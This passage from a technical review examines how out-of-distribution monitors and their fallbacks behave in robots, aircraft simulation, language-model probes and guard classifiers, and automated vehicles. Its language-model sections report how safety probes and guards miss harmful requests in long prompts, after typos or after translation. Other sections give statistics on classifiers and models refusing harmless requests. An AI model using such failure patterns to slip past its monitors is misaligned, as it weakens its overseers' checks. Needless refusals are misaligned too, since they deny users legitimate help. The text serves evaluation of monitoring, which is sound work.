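When researchers inject a change, they know exactly when it started and what caused it, which operators seldom know. Singh could count false alarms because the batches contained no drift. Leest and colleagues could measure each fault's harm by running the model on the same records with and without the fault, a comparison that is rarely possible in real incidents.

However, the results depend on the kind of drift Singh chose. Singh changed age and left the other 13 features unchanged. When a real population ages, working hours, marital status and occupation also change. Tests that use all the features together might then do better relative to KS, so the ranking in Singh's experiment may not hold. Singh also didn't measure any model's accuracy, so the detection rates don't indicate whether the tests caught harmful drift.

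The simulated days without drift also varied unusually little. They were drawn at random from one pool, so they did not reflect weekends, holidays or marketing campaigns, all of which can make a real batch differ from the reference data without harming the model's performance. False-alarm rates in service are therefore likely to be higher than Singh's for the same settings.

Leest and colleagues' main experiments assume that the operator has found every fault and knows how to reproduce it. When they injected four faults at once and hid some from the method, the estimates got worse as more faults stayed hidden. In week 8 of their 12-week example, the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled from the week before and the model's performance dropped sharply, even without the simulated faults. The method missed the drop, and they could not establish its cause.

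## Robot experiments in which an alarm changes the action

An alarm on a robot can change what the monitor receives next, unlike in the image and data-stream experiments, where researchers fixed the inputs in advance. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), describes a robot's work as a closed loop in which each action changes the surroundings and later observations. For instance, a robot reaching for a cup may hide it from the camera. If an alarm makes the robot stop or hand control to a person, that also changes the observations, so the fallback partly determines whether the alarm continues.

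### Alarms that prolong themselves

Suppose a robot arm learned to pick up cups from demonstrations in which the arm never stopped halfway. A shadow triggers an alarm, and the fallback freezes the arm in front of the camera. The arm blocks the view of the cup for longer than it ever did in training, so the out-of-distribution score stays high after the shadow is gone.

If the detector flags 5% of frames during normal movement and 90% while the arm is frozen, and the arm resumes after the first unflagged frame, each false alarm lasts ten frames on average. The arm then spends a third of its time frozen, even though the detector's false-alarm rate on recordings of normal movement would be 5%. Hysteresis would keep the arm frozen for longer. Returning the arm to its starting position instead would probably work better, since that position is common in the demonstrations.

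Missed alarms can also create a feedback loop. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) point out in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that learned controllers can often cope with a brief unfamiliar view, but several in a row are likely to cause errors that build on each other.

### Fallback-Safe MPC

One way to break the loop is to use a fallback that doesn't need the camera. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, build on model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller computes a plan for the next several time steps, carries out the first action and then plans again. Their main example is an aircraft taxiing down a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line from camera images, while internal sensors measure only its speed. The method works as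 follows:

1. Engineers choose the largest perception error the controller must tolerate, here 7 degrees of heading and 1.3 metres of sideways position. A larger tolerance makes normal driving more cautious, and a smaller one triggers the fallback more often.
2. They choose a recovery set, meaning states in which the system can remain safe without the camera. For the aircraft, these are the states in which it has stopped.
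3. At each time step, the monitor compares an OOD score with a threshold. If there is no alarm, the controller computes one plan for continuing the task and another for reaching the recovery set. Both plans must begin with the same action, which the controller carries out.
4. If there is an alarm, the controller follows the rest of the fallback plan from the previous step and then stays in the recovery set.

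The fallback plan has to work for every disturbance and perception error within the limits. Let $\mathcal{R}_k$ be the set of states the aircraft could be in after $k$ steps of that plan, $\mathcal{X}$ the safe states and $\mathcal{X}_R$ the recovery set. The controller requires

$$\mathcal{R}_k \subseteq \mathcal{X} \;\text{ for } k = 0,\dots,T, \qquad \mathcal{R}_{T+1} \subseteq \mathcal{X}_R.$$

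The two plans share their first action, so if an alarm comes at the next step, the aircraft has already taken the first step of a valid fallback plan. If no alarm comes, the remaining steps of that plan, followed by one step inside the recovery set, still form a valid fallback plan. The aircraft therefore has a valid fallback plan at every step, as long as the monitor raises an alarm no later than the first perception error beyond the tolerance.

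### Calibrating on recorded faults

Most of the detectors described so far set their threshold on ordinary inputs, but Sinha and colleagues set theirs on perception faults. They record trajectories for which the true position is known and find the first moment in each at which the perception error exceeds the tolerance. The OOD scores at those moments form a set $\mathcal{A}$. Leaving ties aside, the monitor raises an alarm on a new score $a$ if

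$$\frac{|\{a' \in \mathcal{A} : a' > a\}| + 1}{|\mathcal{A}| + 1} \le 1 - \delta,$$

where $\delta$ sets the risk of a miss. With 39 recorded faults and $\delta = 0.1$, it raises an alarm whenever at most 35 of the recorded scores are higher, which puts the threshold at the fourth-lowest fault score. A new fault from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the 40 possible ranks, and the monitor misses it in four of them, or 10% of the time.

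Each trajectory contributes at most one score, so the scores are independent even though neighbouring video frames are not. This avoids the problem that made the calculations for confirmation rules unreliable. However, the method needs at least 20 recorded faults to limit the total risk to 5% and at least 100 to limit it to 1%. With fewer, the monitor always raises an alarm.

The resulting guarantee covers the behaviour of the whole system:

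$$P(\text{safe throughout}) \ge 1 - \delta - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|+1} - \mathrm{TV}.$$

The last term is the total variation distance between the distributions of situations at the first fault in calibration and in deployment. In the example with 39 faults, the guaranteed probability is 87.5% if the distributions match and 67.5% if the distance is 0.2. The distance can be large even in the same weather, because a different controller takes the aircraft to different places and so produces different images. Sinha and colleagues therefore record the calibration data with the same controller as in deployment, using the true position to trigger the fallback. They can then show that the distance is zero if the mix of environments also stays the same.

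The guarantee therefore covers kinds of shift that the engineers have already sampled. It also assumes a known model of the aircraft's motion, limited disturbances, accurate fallback sensors and a feasible plan at the start. The guarantee does not limit false alarms, so it would still hold with a useless OOD score that stopped the aircraft on most runs.

The system never returns to normal operation after an alarm, so it can't chatter (switch rapidly back and forth between modes), but a single false alarm ends the run. Sinha and colleagues leave the return to normal operation for future work.

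### Tests in simulation

All the tests were simulated. In two drone examples, the controller had a perfect monitor, so these examples tested only the planning. In the first, the drone lost its vision during a landing. Fallback-Safe MPC flew it away, while an ordinary controller crashed it. In the second, the drone had to cross a road where it must not land. Fallback-Safe MPC slowed down and crossed only once it had a feasible plan for landing on the far side. Another controller, which looked for a fallback only after the fault occurred, landed the drone on the road.

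The aircraft tests used a photorealistic flight simulator. Sinha and colleagues trained the perception network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, then exposed it to rain, snow and other conditions. The OOD score was the reconstruction error of a compression model trained on the same images. In 20 illustrative runs without a fallback, rain began after 20 seconds and the aircraft left the runway every time.

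The monitor was calibrated on 100 trajectories and tested on 900 more. The share of faults it missed stayed below the theoretical limit at every setting. With risk limits of 5% or higher, it almost never triggered a fallback when there was no perception fault. With the limit at 10%, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80% of those that stopped would have left it otherwise.

Up to a fifth of the stops were therefore unnecessary, even though the false-alarm rate was near zero. The false-alarm rate is measured against perception faults, not against danger to the aircraft. A sideways error of 1.4 metres counts as a perception fault, but the edge of the runway is 6 metres from the centre line, so the aircraft can often stay on the runway despite such an error. Sinha and colleagues attribute the unnecessary stops to their imperfect OOD score, but even a perfect detector of perception faults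 would stop some aircraft that were in no danger.

### Handing control to a person and taking it back

A system that returns to normal operation needs a rule for when to do so. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) compared two such rules for a robot that can request help from a person. In the older method, SafeDAgger, a classifier predicts whether the robot's next action would differ from the person's by more than a set amount. The robot hands over control when the classifier predicts a large difference and takes it back as soon as the prediction changes.

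LazyDAgger hands over control in the same way. While the person is in control, though, it compares each of their actions with the one the robot would have chosen. The robot resumes only when this measured difference falls below a second, smaller threshold, so the switching has hysteresis.

Both methods were tested on a physical robot that had to smooth a crumpled cloth, align it and fold it into a triangle. The robot had learned from 20 demonstrations, and each trial ended after at most 15 actions. The table gives totals over ten trials per method.

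| | Robot alone | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful trials | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Changes of control, both directions | – | 53 | 21 |
| Actions by the person | – | 34 | 43 |
| Actions by the robot | 119 | 108 | 47 |

SafeDAgger's single threshold led to short turns in which the person took only about 1.3 actions, compared with about four for LazyDAgger. Hoque and colleagues blame these short turns for most of SafeDAgger's failures. The person improved the cloth a little, the robot took over before the difficult part was finished, and five trials reached the action limit.

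The person made 48% of all the actions with LazyDAgger, compared with 24% with SafeDAgger, and some of LazyDAgger's higher success rate may reflect that extra help. LazyDAgger reduces the person's total burden only if changes of control take long enough. If each change takes as long as $L$ actions, the burden is $53L + 34$ for SafeDAgger and $21L + 43$ for LazyDAgger, so LazyDAgger's is lower once $L$ exceeds 0.28. When $L$ is 5, LazyDAgger's burden is about half of SafeDAgger's, at 148 compared with 299.

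The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of hysteresis, because LazyDAgger also measures the difference between the two actions, which SafeDAgger only predicts. In simulated walking tasks with a trained program in place of the person, LazyDAgger did worse on two of the three tasks when the classifier decided when to return control.

A second threshold also doesn't help if the first alarm never comes. Both of LazyDAgger's failures and three of SafeDAgger's happened because the robot did not request help when its planned action was badly wrong.

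### Predicting failure in learned policies

More recently, researchers have tried to predict when a learned policy, a network that turns camera images into movements, is about to fail. Römer and colleagues' detector, FIPER, combines two scores. The first measures how unfamiliar the camera images are to the policy. The second measures how scattered the policy's possible next movements are, based on many samples. Because the policy can handle many unfamiliar scenes, FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores are high over a short window.

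The tests covered three simulated tasks and two physical ones, folding a rope and pushing a chair, with changes such as different block sizes or starting positions. The thresholds were set using only successful runs, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each physical one. The table gives averages over the five tasks, with alarm times as a percentage of the maximum run length.

| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures detected | Successful runs flagged | Time of alarm |
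|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Varies with time | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both scores are high | Band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both scores are high | Constant | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Either score is high | Constant | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| Either score is high | Varies with time | 100% | 95% | 2% |

The time-varying threshold is a high percentile of the successful runs' scores at each moment, so a run has many chances to exceed it. The band and constant thresholds limit the chance that a successful run exceeds them at any point. That limit averaged 5.5% in these tests, but the measured false-alarm rates were 13% and 16%. The proof of this limit covers only successful runs under familiar conditions, and many of the test runs had altered conditions.

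Using a single time step instead of a window flagged most of the successful runs and gave only slightly earlier alarms. Adding up all the scores since the start of a run, as an earlier method does, can be more accurate but much slower to raise an alarm. Failed runs tend to last longer and accumulate higher totals, so this method partly detects that a run is taking too long. Römer and colleagues chose the window and threshold type that worked best across the same five tasks, so the results are probably somewhat optimistic.

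An alarm 30% of the way through a run is useful only if it comes before the failure, and the usual scoring doesn't measure this. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), for example, counts a failure as detected if a warning comes at any point in the run, even after the robot has dropped the object.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, count only alarms that come no later than the mistake. They study robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction as input and output movements. A language model labelled the moment in each video when the failure became apparent. Their detector, VLA-TuG, uses the policy's internal activations and is trained only on the part of each failed run before that moment, because later images show the failure after it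 has happened.

The table gives the average early-detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. SAFE-LSTM is an earlier detector that trains on whole failed runs.

| Test | VLA-TuG, familiar tasks | VLA-TuG, new tasks | SAFE-LSTM, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, new tasks | 67.9% | 40.2% | 40.4% |
| Simulation, new combinations | 67.0% | 47.0% | 41.2% |
| Simulation, new skills | 67.8% | 39.0% | 30.1% |
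| Physical robot | 47.6% | 25.8% | 25.1% |

Neither detector was much better than chance on a new task with a physical robot, since flagging runs at random as soon as they began would score 20%. An early alarm may also coincide with the mistake, so it may not leave enough time to intervene.

VLA-TuG also looks for a threshold that meets both a false-alarm limit and an early-detection target, and reports when it can't find one. Depending on the target, it found no such threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 simulated experiments. When it did find one, the threshold always met both on familiar tasks. On new tasks, it met the false-alarm limit in 40% to 86% of cases, depending on the target. Standard calibration met the limit in at most 21% of cases, though the number of experiments is small.

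Other results from 2026 are similarly modest. *RAFAIL* (2026) describes a detector that tracks task-relevant relationships between objects. It reports a balanced accuracy of 73.4% on three physical tasks, compared with 65.2% for the best alternative. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs left unflagged, so a detector that caught 80% of failures but also flagged a third of successful runs would score about 73%. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Arrieta, 2026) tested general-purpose models that read images and text as monitors for mobile robots. The model that classified situations most accurately often did not give the earliest warnings.

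### How well laboratory trials represent deployment

These trials are better evidence of how a fallback can go wrong than of how often it will. One reason is that researchers can't easily score an alarm and act on it in the same run, because they have to let a flagged run continue to learn whether it would have failed. Detection and false-alarm rates for learned policies therefore come from runs in which the alarm didn't change the robot's action, and they leave out the feedback that could prolong an alarm in deployment. Sinha and colleagues used a simulator, so they could compute the outcome both with and without the fallback. Podolinsky and colleagues paused the policy after an alarm and corrected the robot's movement, for example by guiding a gripper towards a mushroom it was about to miss, but these were demonstrations without a measured success rate.

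The cloth experiment measured outcomes on a physical robot with live alarms, but ten trials give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Eight successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 97%. The difference from SafeDAgger is better supported, since chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 2% of the time.

Failures are also much more common in these tests than would be acceptable in a useful product. Podolinsky and colleagues added harder scenes to one simulated benchmark because the policies did not fail often enough. Suppose a warehouse robot makes 200 attempts a day and fails in four. FIPER's band threshold would detect about three of the failures and interrupt 31 successful attempts, so only 8% of alarms would be true. If half the attempts failed, 82% of alarms would be true.

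Fallbacks are also often harder outside the laboratory. A cloth stays where it is while a person walks over, and Hoque and colleagues explicitly assume that the robot can pause during a change of control. Braking is a safe fallback on a simulated runway with no other traffic, but a stopped aircraft on a busy runway could be a hazard. Engineers would have to account for other aircraft when defining the recovery set, and the stopping aircraft might then need working perception to determine whether it could stop safely.

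## Experiments on language models and the classifiers that watch them

Language models are trained on corpora so large that it is hard to define what falls outside them, according to the survey *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024). A question about tax law in Welsh may look unusual, but the corpus could contain thousands of similar pages. Nobody can look through much of the web to check, as an engineer can with the 20 demonstrations from which a robot learned to fold a cloth.

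Researchers can avoid the problem by training a small model on text they know completely. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) does this with TinyStories, a collection of simple stories generated by GPT-4. The stories should contain no typos, so misspelled words are out-of-distribution for a model trained on nothing else. Operators of large models need a substitute for the unknown training distribution, and four are common.

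### Scores for unfamiliar text

One substitute is the distance from the fine-tuning data, which the operator does know. In *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older language model, to sort news headlines into seven topics. They compared eight detectors, including softmax and energy. Nearest-neighbour distance had the highest AUROC on every test set, but its results varied widely. It scored 99.6% on text in other languages, 80.1% on headlines about new topics and 67.6% on random mixtures of words from familiar headlines. An operator who accepts questions in French but wants to flag new topics would therefore get many false alarms and still miss some new topics.

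Token likelihood uses the language model's own predictions. For a text of $n$ tokens $t_1,\dots,t_n$, the score is

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log p(t_j \mid t_1,\dots,t_{j-1}),$$

which is high when the text surprises the model. Common words get high probabilities in almost any text, however, so a low score doesn't show that the model has seen similar text before. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) corrects for this by comparing each token's probability with its frequency in a large public corpus. Its purpose is to judge whether a text was in the training data. Even a perfect answer to that question would be of limited use to a monitor, since a model can handle many new texts well.

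A monitor can also sample several answers to the same question and measure how often they disagree. If seven of ten answers give one date and three give another, 21 of the 45 pairs disagree, or 47%. This method requires generating ten answers instead of one, and it misses questions on which the model is consistently wrong. It also produces false alarms on requests that have many good answers, such as writing a poem.

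The fourth substitute is a probe, a small classifier that reads the language model's internal activations. A probe usually detects a specific property, such as a request for help with a crime, rather than unfamiliar text in general. But engineers know exactly which texts they trained it on, so they can train it on one kind of text and measure its errors on another. A miss is a harmful request that the probe fails to flag, and a false alarm is a harmless request that it flags.

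### Probes on longer and unfamiliar text

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training data contained short prompts and synthetic multi-turn conversations. The long test prompts were close to a million tokens of mostly computer code, and some had a harmful request inserted. The table gives the error rates. The multi-turn false alarms come from harmless conversations about security.

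| Monitor | Misses, short | Misses, long | Misses, multi-turn | False alarms, short | False alarms, long | False alarms, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 1.0% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
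| Attention within short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 19.7% |

The first two probes learn their weights in the same way and differ only in how they combine the token scores. Suppose a monitor averages the scores and raises an alarm when the average is above 0. If 50 tokens of a harmful request score 4 each and all other tokens score −1, the average is 0.25 in a 200-token prompt but almost exactly −1 in a 900,000-token prompt, so the monitor misses the request in the longer one.

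Taking the highest moving average solves this problem but gives a long text many more chances to raise a false alarm. If one harmless stretch in a million scores above the threshold, a harmless prompt with 1,000 independent stretches has a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm, and one with 900,000 has a 59% chance. Drift monitors that test many features raise more false alarms for the same reason.

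An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token in the average. Training it on both short and long prompts nearly eliminated the misses on long prompts, but cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts alone. Applying attention within ten-token windows and taking the highest result worked almost as well without training on long prompts.

The multi-turn results are less precise. All the false-alarm rates in that column are multiples of 1/61, so the test probably included only 61 harmless conversations. The 75.4% rate would then represent 46 false alarms, which is compatible with a true rate between about 63% and 84%. The difference between the two simplest probes is too large to be due to chance, but chance could explain several of the smaller differences.

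A probe for detecting malicious prompts also did much worse on unfamiliar text. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, trained the probe on 29 public datasets. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 97.4% of malicious prompts from the same datasets. When they left one dataset out of training at a time and tested on it, detection averaged 38.9% across the seven datasets that contained both harmless and malicious prompts. They reset the threshold for each new dataset to keep false alarms at 1%, which an operator couldn't do without labelled examples of the new text.

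In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), AUROC fell less, from above 99% on synthetic test data to an average of about 92% on outside datasets. The probes often raised false alarms on very short messages without context, such as "What's the schedule?"

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, tested how well probes transfer across languages and between single passages and multi-turn conversations. They found that adding a question, such as whether the passage contains violence, before reading the activations made probes more accurate, particularly on unfamiliar kinds of text. They reported AUROC rather than miss and false-alarm rates.

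Some probes hold up better under shift. *Legible Failures* (2026) describes a probe for a narrower problem, where a model mixes up which facts in its prompt belong to which person or object. In all six models tested, the probe still detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did under new vocabulary, new distracting text and a new amount of interfering information. This is a weaker test than the others because the probe could still outperform the model's confidence even if its own error rate rose.

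### Rewording and translating a request

Many systems use a guard, a separate language model that labels a request, a reply or a planned action as safe or unsafe. A guard should assign the same label when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested 19 guards for AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as email and banking software. Each guard read a user's request and the agent's actions so far, then judged whether the next action was safe. The researchers changed only the wording of the request in 1,220 recorded steps, so the correct verdict stayed the same. As a control, they also tested a version that changed only the spaces.

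English rewordings had little effect beyond the placebo. They included typos, terse and polite versions, and paraphrases written by a person. General-purpose guards changed their verdicts at most 1.4 percentage points more often than with the placebo. ShieldAgent, a guard built for agents, changed its verdict 3.5 points more often.

One guard, the open model gpt-oss-120b, changed 12.7% of its verdicts under the placebo, which altered only the spaces. Claude Sonnet 5 changed 1.7% and Gemini 3.8 Flash changed none. Some of the 12.7% is probably random variation between runs. Whatever the cause, a user who submits the same harmless request twice could be allowed once and stopped the next time.

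Translation had a larger effect, raising error rates for some guards and lowering them for others. The table shows error rates for English requests and the change, in percentage points, after translation.

| Guard | False alarms, English | Change, German | Change, Amharic | Misses, English | Change, German | Change, Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 33.8% | +4.7 | +5.0 | 2.3% | 0.0 | −1.7 |
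| Nemotron Nano 9B | 17.2% | −0.7 | −1.4 | 46.0% | +3.1 | +7.4 |
| TS-Guard | 7.1% | +3.6 | +1.8 | 10.8% | +2.6 | −0.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.2% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3% | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Some changes were much larger than the averages. Translating one request for a highly rated hotel in Paris into Turkish raised the share of steps that TS-Guard blocked from 12% to 92%, which would stop the agent almost completely for that user.

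Gemini 3.8 Flash was stable because it could judge these actions from the agent's history alone. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the user's request altogether, its verdicts stayed the same in all 3,660 comparisons. The result doesn't show how stable it would be when the right verdict depends on the request, for example if an agent deletes files and only the request shows whether the user wanted that.

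A guard's verdict can also change when the surrounding text changes. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that adding even one harmless, irrelevant document to the input changed the verdicts of five guards at non-trivial rates.

### Training guards to be consistent

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six open guard models by rewording a language model's replies instead of the user's requests. The guards score each reply from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), and scores below 0.5 count as unsafe. In one example, a guard gave 0.98 to "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." and 0.41 to "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the second reply implies that the conversation is unsafe.

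When the original score was at least 0.75, rewording changed the label of fewer than 1% of replies. For scores between 0.25 and 0.75, the share was 24–83%, depending on the guard. For scores of 0.25 or below, it was 36–75%, but many of these rates are round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75%, which suggests few replies were in this group.

The rates also overstate how often a single paraphrase changes the label, because Pinneri and Louizos counted a reply if *any* of its paraphrases did. If each of ten independent paraphrases had a 5% chance of changing the label, about 40% of replies would be counted.

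The guards were then trained to give all paraphrases of a reply the same score. Using the average score as the target made the verdicts very stable but lowered the larger guards' accuracy on a separate safety test by about 0.7% of its original value. Accuracy fell because this target pushed scores upwards, so the guards called more replies safe. A target that was usually closer to the lower scores reduced label changes less in some cases but raised accuracy by about 2.8%.

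Pinneri and Louizos's figures only partly support their report that the improvement carries over to unfamiliar styles, such as legal language and pirate talk. For replies that the larger Granite Guardian model had labelled safe with high confidence, rewriting in these styles changed 18.9% of labels before the training and 26.9% after it. The figures for the larger Llama Guard were 6.5% and 10.0%. Most of these changes are probably false alarms, since the guard models had rated the original replies as clearly safe.

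### Refusals of harmless requests

A language model's usual fallback is to refuse. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between refusals by a classifier that blocks the request, by the model itself, and by a filter that stops the finished reply. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the provider's classifier blocked 17.4% of requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%. Retraining the model to refuse less would therefore affect only about a quarter of these refusals.

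The measured refusal rate also depends on how researchers count refusals. Over a wider set of prompts, searching for typical opening phrases gave a refusal rate of 32.8% for GPT-5 mini, while a judge that read the replies gave 20.9%. This model often opened with a phrase typical of refusals and then answered. For Claude Opus 5, which refused in a more conversational style, the phrase search gave 7.0% and the judge 11.5%.

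Refusals are less common on ordinary prompts. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares three open models on 100,000 English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Beam refused 2.3%, Nemotron 3 Ultra 2.7% and GPT-OSS-120B 4.3%, as judged by a language model. If those judgements are correct, the figures are upper limits on the share of harmless prompts refused, because some of the prompts may be harmful.

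A classifier with a low average false-alarm rate can still wrongly flag a small group of users often. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the classifiers that Anthropic built to screen Claude's inputs and outputs wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam-style test, and 26.1% of those from GPQA, a much harder test. If errors are independent, someone who asks 20 questions has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm at the MMLU rate and a 99.8% chance at the GPQA rate. If one prompt in 1,000 were a difficult chemistry question, these false alarms would add 0.03 percentage points to the overall refusal rate. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors, which suggests that the smaller ones' limited knowledge of chemistry was part of the problem.

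### Smoothing over tokens and turns

A monitor that scores each token can chatter, just as a camera monitor can from frame to frame. One remedy is an exponential moving average,

$$m_j = \alpha s_j + (1-\alpha)m_{j-1},$$

where $s_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha$ is the weight given to the newest score. Kramár and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.5$. Suppose ordinary tokens score −1 and the threshold is 1.5. A single token with a score of 3 raises the average only to 1, so there is no alarm. If the following tokens also score 3, the average reaches 2 at the second one. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the alarm comes at the tenth.

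The benefit depends on how strongly neighbouring scores are correlated. For independent scores, $\alpha = 0.1$ reduces the standard deviation of the noise by 77%. Neighbouring scores from Itkin's hallucination monitor had a correlation of 0.94. If that correlation faded steadily with distance, the reduction would be only about 21%, with the same delay.

Averaging over even a short span of tokens can protect a probe against typos. David and colleagues found that a typo rotated the model's activations by 43 to 56 degrees at the affected token, but most of the effect disappeared within about ten tokens. A probe that read only the last token of a message was therefore vulnerable to typos near the end. With three or four small typing errors per message, its detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. Averaging over the last 16 tokens reduced this drop from 12 points to 0.9.

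Averaging helped much less when every second word contained a typo. The 16-token average lost 4.5 points and the single token lost 6.9. One probe that averaged over the entire message lost 16.8 points, because nearly all of its inputs had changed. For the original, more localised typos, adding a fixed passage of about 30 tokens after the message and reading the activations at the end of that passage reduced the loss to 0.6 points. The added passage lets the typos' effect on the activations fade before the probe reads them, but this method requires retraining the probe.

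Some guards also use confirmation rules. The streaming guard in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) flags a reply only when two successive tokens look unsafe or controversial, which adds one token of delay. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that linear probes worked best with both smoothed scores and more weight on high-scoring tokens during training.

The delay depends on how fast the model writes and how long each check takes. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a guard that checks one sentence at a time and takes 36 milliseconds per check. An average reply has 160 tokens in 16 chunks, so a model that writes 50 tokens per second takes 3.2 seconds to write one. Pausing for a check after every chunk adds 0.58 seconds. Checking each chunk while the model writes the next adds only 0.04 seconds, for the final check. Either way, the guard can't judge a chunk until the model has finished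 writing it, which takes about 0.2 seconds.

Checking every token avoids that wait but requires a faster guard. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) explains that the verdict arrives before the next token only if the check takes less time than writing a token, 20 milliseconds in this example. With a 36-millisecond check, the system would have to hold text back and show it at about 28 tokens per second.

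Smoothing scores over turns causes a longer delay, because the model may reply in between. Suppose a monitor averages the scores of the last three turns and raises an alarm when the average exceeds 0.5. If the scores are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the average is 0.37 and the model replies. If the next turn also scores 0.9, the average rises to 0.63 and the alarm comes one reply late. The same averaging can prevent a false alarm when a harmless conversation contains a single odd turn.

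Instead of waiting for more text, a classifier can pass uncertain cases to a slower one. Kramár and colleagues sent about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash and measured a lower error rate than with either classifier alone, though the margins of error were wide. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a guard had an error rate of 17.2% on all cases, but 5.5% on those it kept after passing on the less confident half. Its error rate on the cases it passed on must have been about 29%, so the overall benefit depends on how well the second classifier handles them.

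### Evidence from models in service

Most of these error rates come from test sets, even when a company uses the monitor in its products. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes now running in Gemini, and some of their ordinary test prompts came from real traffic. But they constructed the long prompts and generated the multi-turn conversations, and they don't report error rates for the deployed probes.

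According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design that reviews how companies screen requests, Anthropic's original classifiers raised refusals on real Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points. That figure doesn't show how many of the added refusals were mistakes, which languages or professions they affected, or how many harmful requests the classifiers missed. Because harmful requests are rare, people would have to label a large random sample of accepted requests to measure the misses.

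Evidence on slow drift in real traffic is also scarce. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) tests a drift monitor for safety classifiers on a stream assembled from existing data, in which one family of harmful prompts gradually grows to 30% of the traffic. Its 90 readings are not independent samples of traffic because they all come from variations of this one stream. The monitor's settings allow a 30% chance of a false alarm over 19,000 items without drift. A service with a million requests a day would process that many in 27 minutes, and the same rate would produce about 19 false alarms a day.

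## Road incidents involving automated vehicles

After a road incident, investigators and regulators sometimes publish how a deployed system behaved after it flagged something as doubtful. In two well-documented cases, the systems failed in opposite ways. In San Francisco in December 2025, driverless Waymo taxis stopped at dark traffic signals to request help, and some waited so long that they blocked the street. In Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, an Uber test car detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her, but did not brake in time.

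The two incidents show how each system's fallback failed. They don't show how accurate any OOD detector was, because neither company has published the test its software uses to detect uncertainty, which could be an OOD score, a confidence threshold or a fixed rule. They also can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because they are known only through having gone wrong.

### Dark signals in San Francisco

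On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) described its response in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses its passenger service. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases a car first requests confirmation from remote staff and waits for a reply before proceeding. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a post Waymo published three days after the outage, says the company introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages.

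The first signals failed at about noon, but the cars had few problems for several hours. At about 5 PM, requests for confirmation rose far above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 PM and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to depots. Waymo gives no reason for the timing. Sunset was just before 5 PM, so darkness may have contributed, and evening traffic may have too.

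Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted, under the CPUC's definition, as stops from which a car can't proceed without outside help. Over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and the rest required someone to retrieve the car. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority, or SFCTA, puts the number of retrievals at 63 or more. (It also refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which confuses stops with cars.)

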